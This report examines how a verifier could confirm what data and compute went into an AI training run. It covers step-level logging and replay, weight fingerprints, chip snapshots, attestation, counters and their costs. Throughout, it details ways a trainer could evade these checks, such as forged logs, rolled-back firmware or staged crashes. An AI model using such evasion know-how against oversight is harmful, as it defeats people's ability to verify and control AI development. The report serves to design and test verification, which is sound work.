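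Liu and Sharma accept that language models briefly overfit to recent data, but they criticize using this effect to verify a training run, because a model can show the right memorization for every declared item and still have trained on undeclared ones. They compared the 2023 tests with their own method on data that a trainer had secretly added, and the older tests did not detect the additions reliably.

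### Logging every update

Liu and Sharma's software, published in September 2026, logs every gradient step, so the Verifier doesn't have to infer the data from checkpoints saved a thousand steps apart. After logging a step's batch hash and fingerprints, the software uses a hash of the log so far to select the step for checking with a probability of 1%. If the step is selected, the software immediately repeats it with the declared program and compares the results.

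The lottery picks which steps to check after the fingerprints are recorded, so a trainer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. The logged weights at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, which would expose a secret update between two logged steps. Secret data used within a step would cause a mismatch if the software reran that step.

Checking single steps works much better than replaying whole segments between checkpoints when a Prover concentrates its cheating. Suppose a run has a million steps and the Prover uses undeclared data in 300 of them. Repeating a random 1% of steps has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300. If all 300 fall between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, replaying a random 1% of segments takes about as much computing but has only a 1% chance of catching them.

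The declared program also has to be small, because a Prover could otherwise store forbidden text in it and leave that text out of the batches. The software exports the compiled program for one step, measures its size and seals it, so any large amount of information has to enter through the logged data.

#### How the weight fingerprint works

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first shrinks them. It multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ that has far fewer columns than $\theta$, and hashes the product $\theta Q$. If $Q$ has 21 columns, every row of 2,048 weights becomes 21 numbers.

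Many different rows of $\theta$ give the same 21 numbers, so a cheater could in principle change the weights without changing the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change can't be confined to a few weights. Any 21 rows of a random $Q$ are almost certainly linearly independent, so a hidden change to a row of $\theta$ must alter at least 22 of its weights. Whenever the software repeats a step, it checks one random weight directly, and the more weights a change touches, the more likely this check is to find it.

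This proof gives very little protection against the smallest hidden changes. If a cheater altered 22 weights out of 2 billion, a random check of one weight would have about a 1 in 92 million chance of finding the change. Since the software checks only 1% of steps, the chance per step is about 1 in 9 billion. A change that small would probably do little to the model, while ordinary training on extra data alters nearly every weight and the optimizer state.

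The experimental evidence is stronger. The researchers tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint and its other behavior the same. The fingerprint detected every attempt they report. In a separate test, the changes it missed had almost no effect on the model's output.

#### Asking whether a text was used

The log can also show whether a model trained on a particular text. For each batch, the software logs a number for every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, for a length $L$ chosen in advance. If $L$ is 50, an article of 1,000 tokens produces 951 such numbers. A Verifier with a copy of the article can compute the same numbers and search for them in the log. If they are there, the model trained on that text. Their absence shows that it did not, provided the log accounts for every update since a known starting point. The memorization tests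 can only give evidence that a text was used.

Matching works for exact copies, but a translation or paraphrase has different tokens and would produce no match. Checking compliance with a rule against a whole category of text would therefore still require someone to examine the data.

The search numbers may also reveal too much of the text. To compute each one, the published formula multiplies the $L$ tokens by powers of a fixed base, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying one number by the base and subtracting the result from the next number leaves a value that depends on only two tokens. Anyone who knew the base and the prime could try every pair, about ten billion for the vocabulary in these experiments, and gradually recover the text. The software may have protection that the formula doesn't show. Rival states would presumably want the search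 to run inside the trusted cluster anyway.

#### Results and what they rest on

Liu and Sharma ran their tests on up to two GPUs. When 1% of the updates were checked, the system caught almost all substitutions, additions and removals of data that were large enough, judging by earlier research on such attacks, to plant harmful behavior in a model. The detection rates closely matched their theory. For the largest model, with 2 billion weights, training with logging took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as usual.

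However, the log's trustworthiness depends on software that runs on the trainer's own machine. A deliberately scrambled program holds the signing keys, and the trainer must be unable to copy, alter or imitate it. The threat model gives the trainer full control of its own programs, data and storage, but a state would also control the operating system and the hardware. Liu and Sharma had an AI coding agent try to forge a valid log, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and the test is weak evidence that the software would withstand a government laboratory with months to spend. They also describe a version that replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, which would be slower. Chip firmware could perhaps do the same job, but they did not try this.

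### Data generated during training

Reinforcement learning generates training data during the run. The model writes answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each batch therefore depends on the weights that previous updates produced, so the Prover can't commit to these batches before the first step. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his commitment to this case, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to it. Their protocol also does not apply when developers train several models together and each one supplies data for the others.

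Committing to each batch just before training on it solves only part of the problem, because the Prover then knows the current weights and could again design data that push them toward a chosen target. Randomizing the order within the batch helps if the batch is large. Ten items have only 3.6 million possible orders, and a Prover could try them all and pick the most useful one. Choi and colleagues therefore require each new dataset to be large enough that nobody can search through its orders.

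Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data were generated. A language model picks each token at random according to its calculated probabilities, and a seed determines those picks, so an exact rerun with the same weights, task and seed gives the same answer. The researchers think hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model is only generating text. A Verifier could therefore rerun a sample of the answers, score them again and replay the update. The Prover would then have far less freedom to invent answers that push the weights in a useful direction.

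They also propose ways to establish when an answer was produced. The Verifier could supply a random number that the Prover must use in generating the next answers, which would prove that those answers were produced after the number was supplied. The Prover could also send hashes to the Verifier more often, which would prove that the answers existed by a certain time. A chip's log could also prove this if its entries are in a reliable order.

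Combining these suggestions gives a possible log for reinforcement learning. None of these papers reports building one.

| Item | When the Prover could commit to it | How the Verifier could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, settings, scoring program, tasks | Before the run | Inspect them on the trusted cluster |
| Seeds for generating answers | Before the run, or when the Verifier supplies a random number | Recompute them |
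| The model's answers, including discarded ones | Before the update that uses them | Generate a sample again from the nearest checkpoint |
| Scores | Before the update | Run the scoring program again |
| Replies from outside tools, websites or people | When they arrive | Usually impossible to regenerate, so inspect the content |

The log should include discarded answers, because a Prover could otherwise generate thousands of answers and keep only those that suit its purpose. Replies from outside the system are the weakest entries. If a model learns by searching the web or talking to people, a Verifier can confirm that certain text reached the model but can't reproduce that text.

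Liu and Sharma's software already fits part of this scheme, because it hashes each batch as it is used and works with any self-contained update program. It would record the answers that went into an update, but it would not show that the model wrote them, because it covers only training. Liu and Sharma leave other workloads to future work. A log that identified the update program at every step could also help enforce a limit on the share of training done by reinforcement learning, since the Verifier could count those steps.

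The experiments so far give little guidance on how well this would work. Liu and Sharma tested ordinary language-model training on fixed text, as did Choi and colleagues. Baker and colleagues only outline their substitutes for a random data order.

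## What would logging cost?

Training stops while a chip takes a snapshot. The Prover has to store the snapshots, along with the checkpoints and data needed to explain them. Replays use computing time. If an agreement requires replays to reproduce the original results exactly, the training itself also runs more slowly.

Nobody has built the snapshot firmware, so the cost of pauses and storage has to come from arithmetic. The examples below use one imaginary cluster:

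- 100,000 H100s work on a single training job and wait for one another at every step.
- Each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average, as in the inspection example.
- The model has 2 trillion weights of two bytes each, split over 512 chips. Each chip holds a shard of 7.8 GB, and the cluster holds about 195 copies of the model, which work on different data.
- A gradient step takes 4.58 seconds, the figure that *Checkmate* (2025) uses for a run like that of Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta.
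- An H100 costs $2 an hour, as Baker and colleagues assume, so the cluster costs $4.8 million a day.

### Pauses

The cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. If each snapshot pauses its chip for a second and all the other chips have to wait, the cluster is idle for 10,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or 11.6% of the time. That wastes about $560,000 a day.

| Chips in the job | Snapshots a day | Time between snapshots | Training time lost | Chip-hours lost a day |
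|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 minutes | 0.12% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 1.2% | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 seconds | 11.6% | 278,000 |

A job with ten times as many chips takes ten times as many snapshots, and each snapshot pauses ten times as many chips, so the wasted chip time grows a hundredfold. Shavit expected the running costs of his scheme to grow in proportion to the Prover's total compute. That would be true if the Prover added more separate jobs, but not if it made a single job bigger. *Checkmate* finds the same quadratic growth for ordinary checkpoints. It estimates that even a 10-millisecond pause per checkpoint, together with the work lost in crashes, would waste 448 chip-hours a day on 16,384 chips.

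The 11.6% figure is slightly too high because some pauses overlap. If the chips waited for one another only at the end of each step, two pauses in the same step would delay it no more than one, and the loss would be about 9%. But chips that share a model exchange results many times within a step, so the true loss would be between these two figures.

#### How long would a pause last?

During a snapshot the chip has to copy its shard to the host and hash it. An H100 can move its full 80 GB of memory to the host in a little over a second, so copying 7.8 GB would take about 0.12 seconds. *GoCkpt* (2025) puts the limit of one earlier generation of connection at about 12 GB a second. At that speed the same copy would take 0.65 seconds.

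Hashing speed depends on which processor does the hashing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. At that speed, hashing one shard would take three to six seconds, and the cluster would lose a quarter to a half of its time. Shavit's firmware therefore has to be able to use the AI chip's main processor.

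The usual way of computing SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, which leaves most of an AI chip's thousands of threads idle. *Sentry* (2025) instead uses a Merkle tree, in which each thread hashes its own 8,192-byte block and the threads then combine the results in pairs until one hash is left. Hashing an 8.6 GB model this way on an Nvidia A100, the chip generation before the H100, was up to 52 times as fast as using an ordinary processor. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory, and signing the result took 9 milliseconds.

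The two sources suggest that an A100 can hash very roughly 70 to 145 GB a second, although they used different machines. At that rate, hashing a shard would take about a tenth of a second or less. *GPU Accelerated Keccak (SHA3) Algorithm* (2019) cites earlier work that reached only 3 GB a second.

Copying and hashing one shard would therefore take around 0.2 seconds, and the cluster would lose 2% to 3% of its time. Recording all 80 GB of memory would take about two seconds, and the cluster would lose over 20% of its time. *TierCheck* (2026) uses a 3.5% slowdown as the limit when it measures how often a system can save checkpoints. A job could have about 30,000 chips before snapshots passed that limit if each pause lasted one second, or about 150,000 if each lasted 0.2 seconds.

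#### Making the pauses cheaper

The firmware could unfreeze the chip sooner by copying the shard to a spare part of the chip's own memory and doing the rest in the background. At 700 GB a second, the memory speed that *Sentry* gives for modern chips, the copy would take about 0.02 seconds, and the loss would fall to roughly 0.3%. The hashing would still need the processor, but it could run while the chip waits for other chips.

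The spare copy would take up a tenth of the chip's memory, and the firmware would have to stop the Prover's program from changing it until the hash was finished. Background hashing also conflicts with Shavit's rule that a chip stays frozen until a server confirms that it received the hash. The rule could perhaps let the chip keep working briefly and freeze it only if no confirmation arrived.

Developers already save ordinary checkpoints in the background while training continues. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used this method to cut the pause for each checkpoint from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5. Their checkpoints were small because they used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights. For full models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that saving a model with 70 billion weights pauses training for 30 to 60 seconds if the chips wait for the save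 to finish, but less than a second if it runs in the background.

If all the chips took their snapshots at the same moment, the cluster would lose only one second every ten days. But the chips would need a common signal, and Shavit worried that the Prover could delay a signal from a central server. The chips could instead compute a shared schedule from a secret in their firmware, but a Prover that extracted the secret from one chip would know the schedule for all of them.

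Simultaneous snapshots would also make short runs easier to hide. A four-day run would have a 67% chance of falling between two snapshots and leaving no evidence. With independent snapshots, about a third of the run's chips would hold a snapshot of it. Daily simultaneous snapshots would reduce the chance of missing the run to 2% and still take only a second a day.

The simplest remedy is to take fewer snapshots. With one per chip every hundred days, the loss with one-second pauses falls from 11.6% to 1.2%, which saves the Prover about $500,000 a day. In the earlier example, the Verifier would then need about 2,830 inspections a year instead of 772, which requires two more inspectors at 1,000 chips per inspector per year. For very large jobs, more inspections would be far cheaper than more snapshots, provided the threshold is high and the forbidden run lasts at least a few weeks.

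### Storage

The hashes take up almost no space, but the copies they are computed from take up much more. The table uses a 2024 disk price of $90 for 2 TB, from Baker and colleagues, and leaves out the cost of servers, electricity and spare copies.

| What the Prover keeps | Size of one | Per day | Per 30 days | Price of disks for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 32 bytes | 320 kB | 9.6 MB | Almost nothing |
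| Weight shards | 7.8 GB | 78 TB | 2.3 PB | $105,000 |
| Full memory images | 80 GB | 800 TB | 24 PB | $1.1 million |
| Checkpoints, one every 300 steps | 24 TB | 1.5 PB | 45 PB | $2.0 million |

A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. Renting the cluster for the same 30 days costs $144 million, so storing even the full memory images would add less than 1%, and the Prover could reuse the disks. Recording only the shards therefore helps more by shortening the pauses than by reducing storage costs. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds only about 0.01% to costs, but their estimate is for storing the text that users send to a deployed model, which takes up much less space than weights.

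The checkpoints are the largest item. Each one stores every weight and two running averages of it, at four bytes each, or 12 bytes per weight. That comes to 840 GB for a model of 70 billion weights, which matches the figure in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

*BitSnap* (2025) reports that developers usually save a checkpoint every few hundred steps. It also reports two machine crashes a day during the training of OPT, a 2022 Meta model, and eight a day during the training of Llama 3.1. *Checkmate* cites a rate of two failures per 100,000 chip-hours from Meta's Llama 3 training, which also comes to about eight a day on 16,384 chips. At that rate, the imaginary cluster would have about 48 a day. A developer needs only the latest checkpoint to recover from a crash, but a Prover would also have to keep the older ones until the Verifier had finished with them.

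Keeping fewer checkpoints saves space but makes replays longer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the provider keeps only some checkpoints, and a checker recomputes a missing one from the nearest earlier one. Su and colleagues calculated the effect for a fine-tuning run of a million steps that trains 25 million weights. Saving the weights at every step would take 90.6 TiB (a TiB is about 10% more than a TB), while saving them every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 GiB. A Prover can't save space on the weight snapshots this way, because recomputing them would not reproduce the exact bytes.

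Saving checkpoints more often slows training. *LayerCheck* (2026) tested a system that rewrites only the layers that have changed enough, on models small enough to checkpoint at every step. Training still took 12% to 20% longer than with no checkpoints. Occasional checkpoints slow training much less, and companies keep reducing the delay. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a 77% cut in the time that checkpoints block training across a company's production jobs.

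A Prover could also delete most checkpoints early if the Verifier chose what to check while the run was still going. Nguyen and colleagues found that committing to checkpoints one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, instead of all at the end, reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Their models had at most 500,000 weights, but the saving comes from the schedule, so it should carry over to larger models.

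### Replay

How much training the Verifier has to repeat depends on how much of the record the Prover has faked. Suppose the checkpoints divide a run into 10,000 segments, and the Verifier replays a random sample of them.

| Fake segments | Share to replay for a 90% chance of finding one | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |

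Catching a Prover that faked a tenth of its run takes little replay, but catching one that needs only ten false segments takes a great deal. A rule about total compute therefore takes much less replay to check than a rule that a Prover can break in a few hours of training.

The table also assumes that a checker can start at the step it wants to test. Xia and colleagues tested a case where it can't. They fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps, and planted two false reports and one skipped update. After the trainer had sealed the record, the checker picked ten steps at random and had to start each test from an earlier checkpoint. It found a false report at the eighth step it tested, after replaying 34 steps in total. The check took 145 seconds, 40% as long as the training.

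They also tried having the checker spend most of its replays on the 15% of steps that look most unusual, based on the loss and weight-update size that the trainer reports for each step. They compared this with random selection on a smaller model, setting both methods to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false step. When the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate in some steps, the check took 49% or 67% less time, depending on how many steps it had changed. When the trainer had skipped updates, none of the skipped steps stood out, and the check took 38% longer. These results also relied on knowing in advance which steps were false. A state forging a record would presumably make its reports look smooth, so a Verifier couldn't count on these savings.

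Having several checkers repeat the work multiplies the computing required. In Su and colleagues' calculation, a committee of five replays the chosen intervals. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, checking 1% of the run adds 3.1% to the total computing, checking 5% adds 14.3%, and checking 10% adds 28.4%. With a checkpoint at every step, checking even 1% makes the whole job take eight times as much computing, because of the extra hashing, loading and comparing. Nguyen and colleagues' method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, since it begins with a complete reference run. The ten replayed segments were a small part of the total.

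#### Replaying up to a snapshot

Matching a snapshot to a declared run takes a lot of compute in a large cluster, because the replay has to begin at the last checkpoint before the snapshot. In the imaginary cluster, checkpoints are 23 minutes apart, so the average snapshot comes 11.5 minutes after a checkpoint. Replaying those 11.5 minutes takes 19,000 chip-hours, or 19 hours on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips.

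If inspectors opened 62 chips a month, as in the inspection example, they would find about 187 snapshots. Replaying all of them would take 5% of the cluster's compute for the month and require a trusted cluster of about 5,000 chips. Replaying a random one in five would reduce the compute to 1%. This would weaken the test only slightly if the snapshots came from the same run, because they would share one training history. But if the chips had worked on many runs, the Verifier might skip the only snapshot from the forbidden one.

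Shavit thinks Provers would accept an overhead of 1% of their training spending much more easily than one of 20%. For a run of Grok 4's size, which would cost about $280 million at $2 per H100-hour and full speed, those overheads would be roughly $3 million and $56 million. He adds that governments could force companies to pay, but that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification can make states less likely to comply. He would like cheaper tests that establish only a few facts about a run and lead to a replay only when something looks wrong.

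### Making training repeatable

If a replay reproduced the original weights exactly, the Verifier could compare hashes and would not need a tolerance that a forger might exploit. Xia and colleagues achieved this by fixing the order of the chip's calculations. Using the same type of chip and the same software, they replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights and got identical results every time. The models were as accurate as ones trained normally.

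However, training took longer, and the cost grew with the length of the texts.

| Tokens per text | Extra time, 1.5 billion weights | Extra time, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18% | 13% |
| 1,024 | 38% | 26% |
| 2,048 | 79% | 50% |

Almost all of the overhead came from the fixed order of calculation. Hashing the training state after every step added at most 0.74%, although that state is small with LoRA. Liu and Sharma's software, which logs full training runs, added at most 19%.

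Xia and colleagues tested only LoRA fine-tuning, so the overhead of a fixed order could be quite different for a full training run on a large cluster. The overhead also depends on the type of chip. Baker and colleagues point out that Google's TPUs have long given repeatable results, and that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. On GPUs, the rounding method of Srivastava and colleagues does not require a fixed order, but Su and colleagues calculate that verification with it would cost 4.75 times as much as with their own tolerance-based method and need more than 1,000 times as much storage.

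Saving storage would be a poor reason to pay for exact replay, which would let the Prover delete its copies of the weight snapshots because it could recreate them. In the imaginary cluster, disks to store the shards cost about $105,000 a month, while making training 13% to 50% slower would cost $19 million to $72 million a month. Exact replay is worth that much only if the Verifier can't find a tolerance that keeps forgers out. With 0.2-second pauses and a sample of replays, the other costs together might come to about 5%.

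### How long to keep the copies

Shavit would have the Prover keep its checkpoints until the Verifier has inspected them. Deleting copies of the snapshots after a shorter period would make inspections less useful, because the Verifier cannot check a hash without the copy. If the Prover could delete copies after 30 days, 95% of the chips in a long run would hold a snapshot that the Verifier could still check. With a ten-day limit, that share would fall to 63%, and the Verifier would have to inspect 50% more chips. With a three-day limit, it would have to inspect almost four times as many as with 30 days. Keeping copies longer would also give the Verifier more time to find a run after it has ended and to apply better tests.

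The argument for deleting copies early is that someone might steal them. Baker and colleagues discuss this risk for training data and users' prompts, which can include medical records or classified intelligence. They note that merely storing such data may conflict with data protection rules and with what customers want. Some AI companies already offer not to keep users' data at all. The paper suggests several ways to reduce the risk, including:

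- deleting data after a short time, perhaps days, if nothing looks wrong
- encrypting the data and keeping them in a physically secure data center, possibly in their owner's own country
- letting owners of data keep their own logs and hand them over when asked
- exempting people who own only small amounts of data
- keeping only a random sample

Weight snapshots also create a risk of theft. One shard is a small piece of the model and nearly useless alone, but the imaginary cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day of only 512 different shards. After about eight hours, on average, the store would contain every shard at least once. The shards would come from different steps, but late in training the weights change very little from one step to the next, so a thief might be able to assemble a working model. The Prover would therefore have to guard the snapshots as closely as the finished weights. It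 already has to protect its checkpoints, but the rule would make it keep many more valuable files for much longer. Full memory images would be even more sensitive, because they can also contain training data.

Storing a random sample would reduce this risk and might work well for snapshots. In the version that Baker and colleagues think more feasible, the Verifier sees only hashes and picks which of the underlying data the Prover must keep. If the chips in the imaginary cluster report 300,000 hashes in a month and the Verifier picks 1% of them, the Prover can delete the other copies and shrink its store from 2.3 PB to 23 TB. It would still have about 115 of the roughly 11,500 snapshots from the forbidden run in the inspection example. This only works if the Prover can't keep any hashes off the list, so inspectors would still have to read the logs on a sample of chips and check them against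 the list.

Accidental losses should be easy to prevent. An honest Prover that lost 1% of its files would be missing about two of the 187 copies that inspectors ask for each month, and each one would look suspicious. If it kept a second copy of everything on separate equipment and lost 1% of those too, it would be missing both copies of a requested file about once in four and a half years. The second set of disks would cost another $105,000 for each month of snapshots kept. With spare copies, there would be little reason for an agreement to excuse any losses. But the spares would also give a thief another place to steal from, so the Prover would probably want to encrypt them and keep the keys somewhere else. It would then need spare copies of the keys, because losing a key would make every copy it protects unreadable.

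## What would make a chip's log trustworthy and complete?

The inspection arithmetic assumes that the chip's own firmware wrote every hash in the log and that no hash is missing. A Prover could violate the first assumption by installing firmware that records harmless weights, or by extracting the chip's signing key and making up entries elsewhere. It could violate the second by deleting entries, or by running the chip for a while without the logging firmware.

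### Did this chip write this entry?

Secure boot works as a chain of checks. When a chip is switched on, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer stored in read-only memory. This program checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware. Only the holder of a private key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the signature is valid, the next piece runs and checks the one after it.

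Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed this chain of firmware checks for the H100. A small security processor starts first, and on some boards a separate controller also checks its firmware. That processor checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The Secure Processor comes last. It produces attestation reports and can check and decrypt incoming data. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. If the logging code were part of this chain, the Prover could not edit it while the chip was running.

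Secure boot controls what a chip runs, and attestation lets someone elsewhere check the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party can trace back to the manufacturer. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on an H100:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
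2. At startup, the chip combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key.
3. The checker collects the chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. It swaps in its own copy of the last one, verifies each signature and asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
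4. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings.
5. The checker downloads the approved values from Nvidia and compares them with the report.

The second step would be useful for a log. If the firmware signed each entry with a key made this way, a chip that had started with different firmware would sign with a different key, and the Verifier would notice. Nvidia uses the key for attestation reports, so signing log entries with it would take new firmware.

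A Prover could reuse an old but genuine report. The Verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the chip must include in the data it signs.

### Who signs the firmware?

Secure boot shows only that whoever holds the signing key approved the firmware, and the key normally belongs to the chipmaker. Shavit proposes that chipmakers sign only firmware that does the logging. As a precedent, he mentions Nvidia's use of signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

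Chipmakers have already signed many firmware versions that keep no log, though, and a Prover could reinstall one of them. The chip therefore needs anti-rollback protection, which stops it from going back to older firmware. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* gives an example for servers with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Nvidia does not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for users of its confidential modes. The downgrade may still be possible, so a Verifier would have to test whether the chip blocks it.

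The Prover might also delay the firmware update until just before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring chips to attest at an earlier date that they have the new firmware.

If the Verifier doesn't trust the chipmaker, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the chipmaker's key and giving the Verifier the power to approve firmware. But the Verifier might then approve firmware that steals the Prover's weights. An agreement could require signatures from both, so that neither could change the firmware alone.

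### What current chips offer

Most of these features exist in some form on current data-center chips. The table draws on Nertney and Mandakolathur's account of two Nvidia generations, Nvidia's description of its newer Rubin platform, AMD's material on the MI350P, and AMD's 2026 announcement of the MI400 series. These are the makers' own claims.

| Chips | Security features the maker describes |
|---|---|
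| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | Secure boot, built-in identity key, attestation, and Confidential Computing for a single GPU. In the eight-GPU mode, data between GPUs are not encrypted |
| Nvidia Blackwell | The same, with encrypted links between up to eight GPUs |
| Nvidia Rubin | Confidential Computing that covers a whole rack |
| AMD MI350P | Secure boot, secure update and recovery, device identity and attestation |
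| AMD MI400 series | Secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs |

A rack is harder to attest than a chip because many devices must attest to one another. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered how to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. It also covered out-of-band attestation, which uses a separate management channel and could help a Verifier query a chip without relying on the Prover's software.

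None of these features records weights. The makers designed them for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the data center's operator. That design partly suits an audit, because it assumes that the operator controls the host and may be hostile. But it also assumes a customer who wants the protection, whereas a cheating Prover would want to switch the logging off. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that Nvidia's protected mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which a state that owns the chips could attempt.

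O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think software updates alone might be enough for some governance mechanisms, because the updates could reuse secure boot and similar features. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, is based on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers and lists protection against tampering by states as an open challenge.

### Are any entries missing?

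If each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, a Prover can't remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. But it can still cut off the last few entries and present a shorter chain that looks valid. Baker and colleagues list four ways to discover missing workload certificates, and these could also work for a log of snapshots.

The chip could keep a count of its entries, or the entries themselves, in permanent memory that only the trusted firmware can change. The firmware could count by burning a tiny fuse inside the chip for each entry, so that the number can only go up. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip would burn about 180 fuses in five years. An inspector sends a random number, and the firmware returns it with the count and a signature on both. If the count is 41 and the Prover can produce only 40 entries, one is missing. The firmware should probably raise the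 count before it starts a snapshot, because otherwise the Prover could cut the power halfway through and leave no trace. An accidental power cut would also leave a gap, which the Prover would have to explain. The counter's main weakness is that it does not go up when the chip runs without the logging firmware.

A chip without suitable permanent memory could keep the entries in ordinary memory, as long as it never lost power. To prove that it hadn't, the firmware could record the time since startup, or the Verifier could send the chip an encrypted password at startup and ask for it back at the inspection. But every restart erases the record. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,440 failures a month. If even a few hundred of them restarted a chip, the agreement would have to allow for lost records, and a Prover could then erase an incriminating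 entry by staging a crash.

The Verifier could instead compare the computing time in the declared records with the time available on all the Prover's chips. In the inspection example, the forbidden run occupies 3.8% of the chips for 30 days, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within a few percent to expose it. Even in honest use, chips sit idle, break down and wait for one another, and the share of time lost this way could easily vary by a few percent. A Prover could also run its chips faster than their rated speed. Baker and colleagues add that an untrusted chip designer might understate a chip's performance. Inspectors could roughly check the stated performance by comparing the chip with known ones.

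Random snapshots allow a simpler form of this accounting because they occur at a known average rate. In 30 days, 100,000 chips would take about 300,000 snapshots, with a standard deviation of about 550. If the Prover deleted the 11,500 snapshots from the forbidden run, the total would be about 21 standard deviations too low. The check works only on the total, because about 5% of chips would take no snapshot in a month even if nothing were deleted. The Prover could still explain the shortfall by claiming that it had switched off 3.8% of its chips, so the Verifier would want evidence of downtime, such as electricity readings.

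The fourth method is offline licensing, which gives the Prover a reason to deliver every record on time. Baker and colleagues describe a version that limits the Verifier's power over the chips by having a small, known group of the Prover's own chips grant the licenses while the Verifier monitors all communication with that group. The Verifier learns of every request but can't refuse any. The Prover would need spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first group. Licensing also requires more of the hardware than the other methods do. If a Prover disables the license check, the chip keeps working, and the Verifier may learn of it only at the next inspection.

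For weight snapshots, a permanent counter looks like the best of these because it doesn't require unbroken power, an estimate of idle time or a way to shut down the Prover's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest combining several methods.

The logs can also be incomplete because some of the chips doing the work don't keep any. A Prover could connect chips without the logging firmware to chips that have it, and use the ones without it to handle data it didn't want recorded. To prevent this, each chip could require the others in its cluster to present a certificate, signed by the Verifier, showing that they run the logging firmware. Encrypted connections would then make it hard to swap in another chip after the check.

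### Was the logging firmware there all along?

Attestation describes the software that a chip loaded at its last startup. A Prover could run the chip for months on other firmware, restart it with the approved version on inspection day and pass. The counter would still match the log, because neither would have changed while the other firmware was running.

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to close this gap. The first is a firmware update that removes the option to turn off secure boot. Hardware companies have tried such updates before, and researchers found weaknesses in them.

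Another proposal is a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Inspectors would expect it to read zero. It has to be large enough not to wrap around to zero during the chip's lifetime. At a billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would wrap after about four seconds, but a 64-bit counter would take about 585 years. The counter would have to be part of the chip's design, so it could not protect chips already in use.

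The Verifier could also query chips at random times and require each one to return a signed report of its firmware in less time than it would take to restart with the approved version. Each chip signs with its own key, so another chip can't produce its report. Very few queries would be needed, since querying each chip once a year on average would still reach about 310 of the 3,800 chips in the example run during its 30 days. However, the queries need an outside connection, so they wouldn't work in data centers that are cut off from other networks. There, electricity meters could show whether a chip had been working when its firmware recorded nothing.

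### How well has such hardware held up?

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Researchers have also got around secure boot on products from Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. One expert they interviewed said the security community had broken every dedicated security module it had obtained.

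Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the component that starts first and that all later checks depend on.) Such counts also depend on how hard people look, so a chip may have few known flaws because few people have tested it. Baker and colleagues found that chipmakers rarely hire leading outside laboratories to test their products and seldom pay more than $100,000 for reports of even the most serious flaws. Nvidia had no reward program.

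A company can make protections such as secure boot much stronger by continuing to work on them. In the early and middle 2010s, iPhone owners could often get around secure boot, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. This is weaker evidence of what a government might achieve with methods it keeps secret.

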